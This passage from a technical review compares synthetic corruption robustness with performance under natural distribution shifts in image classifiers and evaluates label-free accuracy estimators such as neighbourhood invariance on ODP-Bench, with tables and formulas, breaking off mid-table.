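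$$E(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line predicts a drop of 0.7 in the logit of accuracy. A standard model that scores 0.80 on the original test set would then score about 0.665 on the shifted set, and one that scores 0.90 would score about 0.817. A model that scores 0.80 on the original set and 0.75 on the shifted set therefore has an effective robustness of 0.75 − 0.665 = 0.085, and one that scores 0.90 and 0.76 has an effective robustness of 0.76 − 0.817 = −0.057.

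A model can also rise above the line by getting worse. One ResNet-50 in the study, trained on pictures with defocus blur, has an effective robustness of 1.3 points on ImageNet-V2, about as much as a large network first trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures is 31.9%. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ with the model $f$ it was derived from:

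$$R(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f).$$

A useful change to a model should make both quantities positive.

### The models and the seven natural shifts

Of the 204 models, the paper classes 78 as standard, 86 as using some measure to improve robustness, and 30 as trained on much more data. It does not explain the other ten. The 213 test conditions include 38 kinds of corruption, a set of pictures redrawn in other artistic styles, and four adversarial attacks.

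Three of the seven natural shifts are ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The other four come from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, each of which provides two tests. The first uses single "anchor" frames as new photographs. The second, the study's closest equivalent to a flip test on unaltered pictures, gives a model credit only if it is right on the anchor and on all of up to 20 neighbouring frames that look the same to a person.

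Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set predicted accuracy on the shifted test sets very well. Among standard models, a linear fit explained essentially all the variance on ImageNet-V2, 95% on ObjectNet and on the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 83% on the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust. This leaves little for a second predictor to explain. ImageNet-A needed two lines, one for models less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to select its pictures and one for more accurate models.

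### Corruptions against new photographs

Three models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy show how loosely the two kinds of robustness are tied:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.13% | 41.59% | −0.77 points |
| ResNet-50, strong augmentation | 75.82% | 58.29% | −0.08 points |
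| ResNet-152, trained on 11,000 classes | 76.18% | 47.33% | +2.09 points |

Strong augmentation added nearly 17 points on corrupted images and less than one on new photographs. The network trained on more classes gained much less on corrupted images, but it had the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 of any model more accurate than ResNet-50.

These differences are small. With 10,000 pictures in the test set, the standard error of one accuracy figure is about half a point, and noise of that size pulls correlations towards zero. Testing all the models on the same pictures removes some of this noise, but the correlation of 0.24 may well understate the true link on ImageNet-V2. On ObjectNet, the correlation with corruption robustness was −0.01. Noise is a less convincing explanation there, because the models fall further from the line.

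An appendix breaks the comparison down by alteration. The correlations below exclude the standard models, since those define the line. I used ImageNet-Vid-Robust for the video columns; the correlations for YTBB-Robust are similar but mostly slightly weaker.

| Robustness to | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | Video anchors | Worst nearby frame | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
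| Average of attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Saturation | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |

(The two averages differ by up to 0.07 from the figures given elsewhere in the paper.)

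The often-quoted 0.24 is therefore just one value in a table whose values vary. Corruption robustness somewhat predicts results on video frames, but is almost no help in predicting results on ObjectNet or ImageNet-A. The paper's summary that there is "often little to no transfer" fits the newly collected photographs better than the videos.

The −0.64 for fog is the oddest result. The adversarially trained models do best on nearby frames, but Taori and colleagues note that such models get worse at low-frequency corruptions such as contrast changes. They probably get worse at fog too, so this one group of models could produce most of the −0.64.

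### Why brightness and blur predicted better than the average

Robustness to brightness changes has a correlation of 0.56 with robustness on ImageNet-V2, more than twice that of the average corruption. Even so, training on brightened and dimmed pictures did not help. A ResNet-50 trained that way had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with −0.36 without that training, and its ordinary accuracy was almost a point lower. Training on saturation changes gave −0.27. Taori and colleagues report the same lack of benefit for Gaussian and defocus blur, except in models like the blurred one above, which are far less accurate to begin with.

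The most likely explanation for the correlation is that training on a wide range of photographs improves accuracy on both altered images and new photographs. Such a range includes many kinds of lighting and focus, and also many varieties of each object, such as different teapots. Training on brightened copies adds variety in lighting but not in objects. The study also found that training on one corruption mostly helped with that corruption and seldom with others, which fits this explanation.

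If that is right, stability under brightness changes could still help in choosing among finished models, but only if they weren't trained for it. When models are trained for this stability, a good score no longer indicates broad training, which is what made the score informative.

Even as a sign of real-world performance, stability under these corruptions is unreliable, because the correlation changed with how the altered images were saved. The study applied most corruptions twice, once in memory and once using the public ImageNet-C files, which are also JPEG-compressed. For Gaussian blur, the correlation with ObjectNet was 0.40 with the files and −0.07 in memory. For brightness, it was 0.48 with the files and 0.11 in memory. Some model and condition pairs are missing, so the two versions may not cover exactly the same models.

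### Steadier across video frames, and less accurate

On the harsher video test, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Here, stability under synthetic changes carried over to natural images, though these images barely differ from each other.

Among ResNet-50s, which can be compared like for like, adversarial training gave an average effective robustness of 4.3 and 3.9 points on the two collections, but a relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7. The adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy between the anchor frame and the worst nearby frame than other models of the same accuracy. However, they were so much less accurate on the anchor frame that an ordinary ResNet-50 was still right more often at its worst frame. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 62.4% on ImageNet, nearly 14 points below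 the ordinary version.

A model can be both steady and accurate. An EfficientNet trained with the help of 300 million extra pictures had effective robustness of 2.4 and 7.4 points on the same tests and was also the most accurate model on ImageNet. It was the only model trained on extra data that had both high accuracy and a substantial gain on these tests.

Without controlling for ordinary accuracy, Gu and colleagues had reported correlations near 0.95 between steadiness on video and accuracy under colour changes such as brightness and saturation. Taori and colleagues controlled for it and found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. Their videos had also been checked more carefully, so the control may not account for the whole difference. One of their models, trained on saturation changes, gained little steadiness on video. It lost 1 point of accuracy under saturation changes, compared with 12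 for the baseline, but 18 points on nearby video frames, compared with 19 for the baseline.

### Choosing the corruptions more carefully

An average over corruptions depends on which corruptions are included, so the weak relationship might be due to a badly chosen list. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tried to choose a better one. They started with 40 corruptions and tested which ones overlap, meaning that training on one helps with the other.

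Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be copies of a network trained on corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, and $s$ a copy trained on clean pictures only. Write $R_c^m$ for the accuracy of $m$ under $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. The overlap is

$$O_{12} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{s}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{s}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{s}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{s}}\right)\right\}.$$

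If training on blur raises the ratio under blur by 0.20, and training on noise raises it by 0.10, the fraction for blur is one half. The score is the average of this fraction and the one for noise, which is the gain under noise from training on blur divided by the gain under noise from training on noise.

Clustering the 40 corruptions by their overlaps gave six categories, five of which have an obvious meaning: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour. Across 21 models, the average correlation between robustness to two corruptions was 0.67 when they came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different ones. This suggests that a single test, such as rotation, is a poor measure of a model's general robustness.

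Laugros and colleagues then drew thousands of random benchmarks from the categories and checked how well each predicted the loss of accuracy on natural test sets. They compared these with two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-P contains sequences of slightly changing pictures, and its score is a flip rate.

| Natural test set | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P (flip rate) | 6 corruptions from 2 categories | 18 corruptions from 6 categories |
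|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.857 | 0.920 | 0.691 | 0.785 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.823 | 0.695 | 0.796 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.667 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.565 | 0.437 | 0.635 | 0.707 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.641 | 0.511 | 0.651 | 0.725 |
| Mean | 0.702 | 0.650 | 0.668 | 0.748 |

Among benchmarks with six corruptions, the mean correlation rose with the number of categories covered, from 0.668 with two to 0.694 with three and 0.716 with all six. Among benchmarks with twelve corruptions, it fell from 0.740 to 0.680 as one category came to dominate. Anyone who has to use synthetic tests should therefore spread them evenly over different kinds of change.

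The improvement over ImageNet-C is small, however, and it reverses on ImageNet-V2. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.87. The comparison between benchmarks is more precise than that because they all use the same models, but a mean gain of 0.046 is still weak evidence.

ImageNet-C predicts ImageNet-V2 at 0.857 here but at about 0.24 in the earlier study, and differences in clean accuracy may be part of the reason. Laugros and colleagues measure robustness as the plain drop in accuracy, which they acknowledge is fair only between models of similar clean accuracy. They say their models meet this condition, but that is hard to accept because the pool runs from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures. Models matching those descriptions score 62.4% and 84.2% on ImageNet in Taori and colleagues' table. More accurate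 models tend to lose fewer points on both ImageNet-V2 and corrupted images, so accuracy alone could produce a good part of the 0.857. It could also produce a good part of the flip rate's 0.920, which would otherwise be the best result for stability in either study.

### Accuracy on the line

The straight line behind effective robustness also appears on datasets other than ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted their accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. They used a probit scale ($\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution), which behaves much like the logit. The line explained over 99% of the variance for shifts from CIFAR-10 to four other image sets with matching classes, and 98% for a shift to satellite images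 from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line and rarely off it.

They offer a simple model of why this happens. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the picture $x$ be a normally distributed vector with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(z)$ with

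$$z = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

Now let the shift change the mean to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these gives

$$z' = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,z + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any $\theta$ chosen independently of it, so the last term nearly vanishes. Every classifier then falls on one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. In this setting, a flip rate could add almost no information, because accuracy on familiar data already determines accuracy on shifted data.

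The same algebra shows where stability could matter. Suppose the pictures vary more in some directions than in others, with covariance $\Sigma$, and the shift adds noise of variance $s^2$ equally in all directions. Then

$$z' = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta + s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}}.$$

The new term, $s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, is the variance that the noise adds to the classifier's score. Two classifiers can be equally accurate on clean pictures but differ in this term, so measuring how much noise changes each one's scores would help predict which is more accurate on noisy pictures.

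Miller and colleagues compared models' accuracy on original and noisy CIFAR-10 images. When the noise was equally strong in all directions, a linear fit explained only 44% of the variance. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, the fit explained 93%. This supports a narrow version of the stability argument, that a noise test can add information when the deployed model will encounter that noise. It gives no reason to expect the noise test to predict performance in a new country.

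### Where the line weakens or reverses

In Camelyon17, models classify patches of tissue images by whether they contain tumour. Models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they had trained on had between about 50% (chance) and 95% accuracy at a new hospital. This spread remained after averaging over ten training runs per model. Strong data augmentation reduced it considerably. The differences between hospitals came largely from staining and imaging, which image alterations can partly imitate. A stability score that needs no labels would be most valuable in this situation, but Miller and colleagues did not compute one.

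For wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. The lines explained 88% of the variance among the pretrained models and 54% among the others. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet made models more invariant to viewpoint, which would help with unfamiliar cameras. They note that pretraining did not shift the line for satellite pictures, which are all taken from directly above. The conjecture is appealing, but they did not test it by measuring invariance.

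The line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data can even slope downwards. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite pictures in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. They replaced labels with wrong ones at a rate of 0.5. Among networks that had memorised every training label, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on shifted data. The relationship was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker for networks that had stopped short of memorising the wrong labels. They found the same reversal on coloured handwritten digits with enough label noise.

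Their explanation starts with the wrong labels. To memorise a wrongly labelled image, a network has to use some detail unrelated to the object, and a shift can disturb any such detail. A larger training set has more wrong labels, so the network uses more of these details. In their simulations with noisy labels, more data raised accuracy on familiar pictures and lowered it on shifted ones. This effect also required false clues in the data. Few real datasets are as badly labelled as the satellite set was, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it is common.

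Reversals also occur without such deliberate tampering. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that models that do better on data like their training data sometimes do worse on data that differ from it. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped curve instead of a line when the data contain false clues.

The line may depend on which test sets are used. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that it appears because popular test sets lack the harmful kind of shift, in which a false clue stops working. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched within such sets and found groups of related pictures on which the line does not hold.

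This criticism also applies to effective robustness. If a test set contains few cows on beaches, a model that relies on grass to recognize cows will still fall on the line. But the criticism is no reason to prefer the flip rate, which doesn't detect this shortcut either.

### Current pretrained and image-text models

The 204 models predate the spread of vision-language models such as CLIP, which can classify images without any training on ImageNet. In these and other recent networks, robustness to corruptions still seems only weakly related to robustness to natural shifts, though the evidence is more limited.

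The best comparison is by Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*. They scored 326 models on ImageNet-C and on five sets from other visual domains, dividing each accuracy by the model's clean accuracy. They also compared groups of models that differ in one respect:

| Change | Score on corruptions | Score on other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, more training data | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
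| Self-supervised start, then fine-tuning | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| Semi-supervised training | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.59 → 0.59 |
| Adversarial training | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Image-text model with the same backbone | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

The image-text models in the last row were no steadier under corruption than ordinary models with the same backbone, but their performance did not drop, on average, on pictures from other domains. Testing them only on corrupted images would not have revealed their greatest strength. The two scores moved in the same direction in five of the paper's ten comparisons of this kind. Over all 326 models, robustness to adversarial attacks had no significant correlation with either score, much as Taori and colleagues had found for ImageNet-V2.

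The two scores are related. CLIP-L/14 and an ordinary ResNet-50 both have a clean accuracy of 0.76, but CLIP scores much higher on corruptions (0.76 against 0.51) and on other domains (1.04 against 0.50). Hesse and colleagues observe that most of the qualities they measured improve together.

Dividing by clean accuracy is also a weaker control than effective robustness. On the invented line used earlier, two standard models with no effective robustness would have ratios of 0.83 and 0.91 because their clean accuracies are 0.80 and 0.90. Any overall correlation between the two scores could therefore still reflect accuracy. The name "natural" also fits only part of the test, because three of the five other domains are stylised pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes made from existing images. For a model that never trained on ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy is not in-distribution accuracy, so it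 isn't clear which line the model should be measured against. Familiarity partly explains the image-text models' success, since their training data include drawings and paintings, but Hesse and colleagues found that these models still beat others trained on similarly large collections.

Training for stability has not clearly helped these models more than it helped the ResNet-50s. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compares CLIP with versions trained to resist adversarial attacks, on classification, outlining objects and answering questions about pictures. The robust versions did worse than plain CLIP in most of the tests with naturally difficult images. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, which may explain part of the gap, but plain CLIP would still be the better choice for such images, despite being less stable.

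## Estimating accuracy on unlabelled images: ODP-Bench

Taori and colleagues could compare models on new photographs because the photographs had labels. An engineer with pictures from a new hospital or camera usually has no labels for them, but still wants to estimate how accurate a trained classifier is on them. If the engineer is choosing among several classifiers, ranking them may be enough. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the ranking task for medical images, where the engineer has labelled pictures from the original source and unlabelled pictures from the new one.

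Ranking models is easier than estimating their accuracy, because a score can put ten models in the right order and still be useless as an estimate of how often any of them is right.

### Neighbourhood invariance

Neighbourhood invariance is a stability score designed for this situation. Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, proposed it in a revised version of their paper on local manifold smoothness. The algorithm has four steps:

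1. Take an unlabelled picture from the new setting and make ten altered copies.
2. Run the classifier on the original and on all ten copies.
3. Find the most common label and the share of the eleven pictures that received it.
4. Average that share over all the pictures.

For a picture $x$ and alterations $g_1, \dots, g_N$, one of which leaves the picture as it is, the score is

$$\mu(f,x) = \max_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(g_i(x)) = j].$$

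If the classifier answers "teapot" nine times and "vase" twice, its neighbourhood invariance on that picture is 9/11, or about 0.82. Unlike the flip rate, this score doesn't depend on whether the original was one of the nine. It also doesn't use the classifier's confidence, whereas effective invariance, the score used on the 150 classifiers, does.

The choice of alterations matters much more than the number of altered copies. Ng and colleagues tried random shifts, erased patches, flips with crops, and RandAugment, which combines standard alterations at random. RandAugment was the most dependable. On pictures of digits, scores based on flips and crops ranked models in roughly the wrong order, probably because a mirrored or cropped digit often has no correct label. In a test on product reviews, one altered copy worked nearly as well as a hundred.

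### Thresholded confidence and agreement between models

Average thresholded confidence estimates accuracy without altered copies of the pictures. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use labelled pictures from the original source to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of those pictures above it equals the model's accuracy on them. The estimated accuracy on new pictures is the share of them above the same threshold. If a model is right on 800 of 1,000 labelled pictures, and 800 of the 1,000 (not necessarily the same ones) have confidence above 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 55% of the new pictures exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 55%. Garg and colleagues reported estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

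The other main rival method needs several models. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer. When accuracy on shifted data plotted against accuracy on familiar data forms a straight line, agreement tends to follow a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an engineer can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to convert each model's accuracy on familiar data into an estimate of its accuracy on the new pictures. Baek and colleagues do not claim that this always works, but the engineer can check whether the agreement rates lie on a line.

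### The original evidence

Ng and colleagues tested 4,644 models and concluded that neighbourhood invariance matched or beat the other methods in almost all settings. However, 3,759 of those models classify text. For images, they compared the score with thresholded confidence using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order:

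| Test sets | Neighbourhood invariance (RandAugment) | Thresholded confidence (better version) |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted versions of ImageNet | 0.724 | 0.703 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.586 | 0.248 |
| CIFAR-10 and similar sets | 0.768 | 0.548 |
| Digits | 0.642 | 0.682 |

A $\tau$ of 0.724 means that the score ordered about 86% of pairs correctly. The score was much worse at estimating accuracy itself, with errors of about 12 percentage points on the shifted ImageNet sets and 31 on ImageNet-A. Thresholded confidence was no better. To get these estimates from neighbourhood invariance, Ng and colleagues fitted a line to the known accuracy of other models on the same test set, which an engineer without labels could not do.

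The large gap on ImageNet-A may have arisen partly because ODP-Bench did not reset the threshold in thresholded confidence for that dataset's shorter list of classes. It kept the same threshold because it does not assume that the user knows which classes will occur. An engineer who does know could reset it.

Ng and colleagues also found a limit to their score in an artificial task. They trained 200 small networks on points near one pole of a 16-dimensional sphere, then tested them at increasing distances. Near the training data, more stable networks were more accurate. This correlation vanished by about a quarter of the way to the opposite pole and was negative beyond that. Thresholded confidence showed almost the same pattern. They point out that a classifier far enough from its training data may give the same answer for every input, which gets a perfect stability score.

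### Ten methods on 29 datasets

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *ODP-Bench*, covering ten methods, 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they calculated Spearman's $\rho$ between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. If a method ranks four models correctly except for swapping two neighbours, $\rho$ is 0.8. Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if $\rho$ exceeds 0.7. But a method with a high $\rho$ can still misorder the models it ranks highest. On one test, thresholded confidence had a $\rho$ of 0.952 overall but only 0.455 among its top ten models.

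Two of the datasets, Amazon and CivilComments, contain text. Yu and colleagues did not run neighbourhood invariance on them because altering text is less straightforward. Ng and colleagues had in fact done so with some success, so those two datasets tell us nothing about the score either way. The remaining 27 contain images:

| Shift | Test set | Neighbourhood invariance | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Best of the nine rivals |
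|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C | 0.818 | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Corruption | CIFAR-100-C | 0.868 | 0.948 | 0.971 | 0.985 |
| Corruption | ImageNet-C | 0.790 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Corruption | TinyImageNet-C | 0.530 | 0.617 | 0.740 | 0.839 |
| Style | OfficeHome | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Style | ImageNet-R | 0.859 | 0.742 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| Style | ImageNet-Sketch | 0.846 | 0.961 | 0.838 | 0.987 |
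| Style | PACS | 0.825 | 0.708 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Style | DomainNet | 0.235 | 0.841 | 0.433 | 0.874 |
| Data collection | CINIC-10 | 0.867 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Data collection | ImageNet-V2 | 0.845 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Data collection | STL-10 | 0.825 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Data collection | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Data collection | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.766 | 0.717 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
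| Data collection | VLCS | 0.699 | 0.472 | 0.777 | 0.777 |
| Hospital | Camelyon17 | −0.513 | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.796 |
| Camera position | ObjectNet | 0.875 | 0.794 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| Camera position | iWildCam | 0.540 | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.669 |
| Camera position | TerraInc | 0.355 | 0.370 | 0.422 | 0.440 |
| Background | NICO++ | 0.929 | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.970 |
| Background | Waterbirds | −0.194 | 0.219 | 0.473 | 0.825 |
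| Time | ImageNet-Vid | 0.556 | −0.095 | 0.654 | 0.743 |
| Time and region | FMoW (satellite) | 0.299 | 0.964 | 0.859 | 0.964 |
| Laboratory batch | RxRx1 (cells) | −0.538 | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.983 |
| Selected errors | ImageNet-A | 0.818 | 0.503 | 0.197 | 0.530 |
| Demographics | CelebA (faces) | 0.027 | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0.602 |
| Demographics | CheXpert (X-rays) | −0.786 | 0.052 | −0.530 | 0.782 |

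Yu and colleagues conclude that most methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts, and the averages support this. Neighbourhood invariance averages 0.75 on the four corruption sets and 0.47 on the other 23. Thresholded confidence falls from 0.86 to 0.64, and agreement from 0.91 to 0.61. One of the 23 sets, Waterbirds, is partly synthetic.

"Generally fail" is too strong for the better methods. Neighbourhood invariance exceeds 0.7 on 12 of those 23 sets, and its median across all 23 is 0.77, against 0.80 on corruptions. Its typical result is therefore nearly as good on a natural shift as on a corruption, but its failures are far worse. On four of the 23 sets, the steadier models tended to be less accurate, and an engineer with no labels would have no obvious way to notice.

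The last column overstates how well the rivals would do in practice, because nobody can know in advance which of the nine methods will do best. Neighbourhood invariance has a higher correlation than thresholded confidence on 11 of the 23 sets. It beats all nine rivals on CINIC-10, STL-10 and ImageNet-A.

On seven image datasets, at most one of the ten methods was effective, and only on ImageNet-A was that method neighbourhood invariance. ImageNet-A therefore fits well with the claim, repeated in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), that neighbourhood invariance stays robust where other methods fail, but the other six datasets do not. On both wildlife-camera datasets, iWildCam and TerraInc, no method reached 0.7.

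Some of the confidence results also look suspicious. Thresholded confidence has correlations of 0.993 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.961 on ImageNet-Sketch, which both keep all 1,000 classes, but its correlations on the four ImageNet sets with fewer classes range from −0.095 to 0.794. The threshold may have been wrong for the shorter class lists, as it may have been in the earlier comparison, although harder pictures could also explain the difference.

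### Why the score works on some shifts and fails on others

For a single model, such as each of the six networks tested on ImageNet-C, stability predicts accuracy because both fall as corruption gets stronger. This explanation doesn't directly apply to ODP-Bench, which compares different models on the same pictures. The likely explanation there is that the models that noise disturbs most become less confident, change more answers and make more mistakes.

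Yu and colleagues found that neighbourhood invariance correlated less with accuracy as the corruption in ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C became more severe. The main results use only the strongest level for these two datasets, so 0.790 and 0.530 understate how well the score does on milder corruption. But the score still reached 0.929 on NICO++ and 0.875 on ObjectNet, so a large shift alone is not enough to make it fail.

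A change of background isn't enough either, since NICO++ and Waterbirds both change the background but give very different results. The task in Waterbirds is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and in the training images the background nearly determines the answer. The test set consists entirely of waterbirds on land. A model that relies on the background will call most of them landbirds, and its errors will be as stable as those of the network that judged cows by the grass.

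This can turn the ranking upside down. Suppose one model judges almost entirely by background, gets 10% of the test pictures right and keeps 98% of its answers when they are altered. Another gives weight to both bird and background and gets 55% right. Many of its decisions are close, so it keeps only 85% of its answers. A stability score puts the first model on top. With two possible answers, a model tends to be least stable when it is torn between them, and becoming firmly wrong raises its score just as becoming firmly right does. (The invented numbers illustrate a mechanism that the benchmark did not measure.)

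Yu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the test pictures show blond men. Models learn to associate blond hair with women, so they confidently give the wrong answer. To check whether the failure came from this false clue or just from the narrowness of the test set, they tested each of the seven categories in PACS separately, since PACS has no false clue that strong. Neighbourhood invariance still had correlations between 0.760 and 0.851, so narrowness is unlikely to be the cause. This does not prove that the false clue is responsible, because PACS differs from the failed datasets in many other ways, and nobody added or removed a clue while holding the rest fixed.

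Their explanation for the NICO++ results is that mostly the pictures change, while the relation between picture and label stays much the same. The NICO++ paper had measured both kinds of change, but ODP-Bench did not test whether the difference between them accounts for the correlations, and it did not test overconfidence directly. On PACS, neighbourhood invariance worked better for models that started from CLIP than for those that started from ordinary supervised training. Yu and colleagues attribute this to better-calibrated confidence.

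Standard alterations were designed for everyday photographs, which may also explain the negative results on cells, tissue and X-rays. A change of colour or contrast that leaves a teapot recognisable may remove what distinguishes one treated cell from another. Yu and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. Sampling error could also explain the Waterbirds correlation of −0.19, which comes from 30 models made from only six pretrained starting points with five random seeds each. Even if all 30 were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly −0.5 to 0.2. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the correlation of −0.79 on CheXpert.

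### Ordinary accuracy as a predictor

None of the ten methods simply ranks the models by their accuracy on familiar labelled pictures, which is a serious omission because the developer usually has that figure already. The agreement method comes close to doing this. In its simplest form, it uses the same straight line to convert every model's familiar accuracy into an estimate, so the order of the models does not change if the line slopes upwards. Neighbourhood invariance had a higher correlation than agreement on 6 of the 23 image sets without standard corruptions.

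Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, made the missing comparison for several other easily made measurements. They fine-tuned over 31,000 versions of networks from nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, on 36 datasets. This gave 172 pairs of a familiar and a shifted dataset. On familiar data, they measured accuracy, calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy), resistance to adversarial attacks and accuracy under 17 corruptions. They did not measure flip rates, so accuracy under corruption is the closest measurement to a stability score.

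Familiar accuracy was the best single predictor of accuracy under natural shift. Corrupted accuracy also correlated strongly with accuracy under natural shift, but it added little once Wenzel and colleagues adjusted for familiar accuracy, much as effective robustness does. Corrupted accuracy was more informative for models trained on artificial pictures, such as sketches, and tested on real ones than for the reverse.

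They also tested invariance in the sense of a stable relation between features and labels, using groups that an algorithm inferred from a single dataset. This invariance did not predict accuracy under shift but did help predict calibration.

Familiar accuracy was the dominant predictor, but it did not predict well everywhere. The points formed a line for some pairs and a shapeless cloud for others. Sometimes models with nearly identical familiar accuracy differed widely on the shifted data, and sometimes all the models failed on it. An additional measurement would be most useful in these cases, but the corruption tests did not reliably provide one.

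Labelled data from a different shift did help. Average accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task predicted accuracy on the target better than familiar accuracy did, and it added information after the adjustment. A single extra dataset may still be misleading. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026), a study of pictures from swallowed capsule cameras, found that the usefulness of the original ranking depended on the target. Model rankings on the two outside datasets agreed only weakly.

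No score fixed in advance can avoid this problem completely. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) points out that if two models swap ranks between one target and another, any score that gives each model a single number must rank them wrongly on one of the two. This applies to familiar accuracy and to a flip rate measured once on the developer's own pictures. Neighbourhood invariance can at least change its ranking between targets, because the engineer calculates it on the target pictures.

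### Methods from 2026

Two newer methods have been tested on both synthetic and natural shifts, and neither uses altered copies of the images. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAP, which blends the classifier's probabilities with those of a separate model, CLIP, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. FRAP then measures how well the classifier agrees with the blend and converts that agreement into an accuracy estimate, using a threshold set on familiar data.

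Eight of their dataset families have both kinds of shift. These are the average errors over the eight, in percentage points:

| Method | Synthetic shifts | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 11.5 | 15.4 |
| Thresholded confidence | 7.9 | 9.5 |
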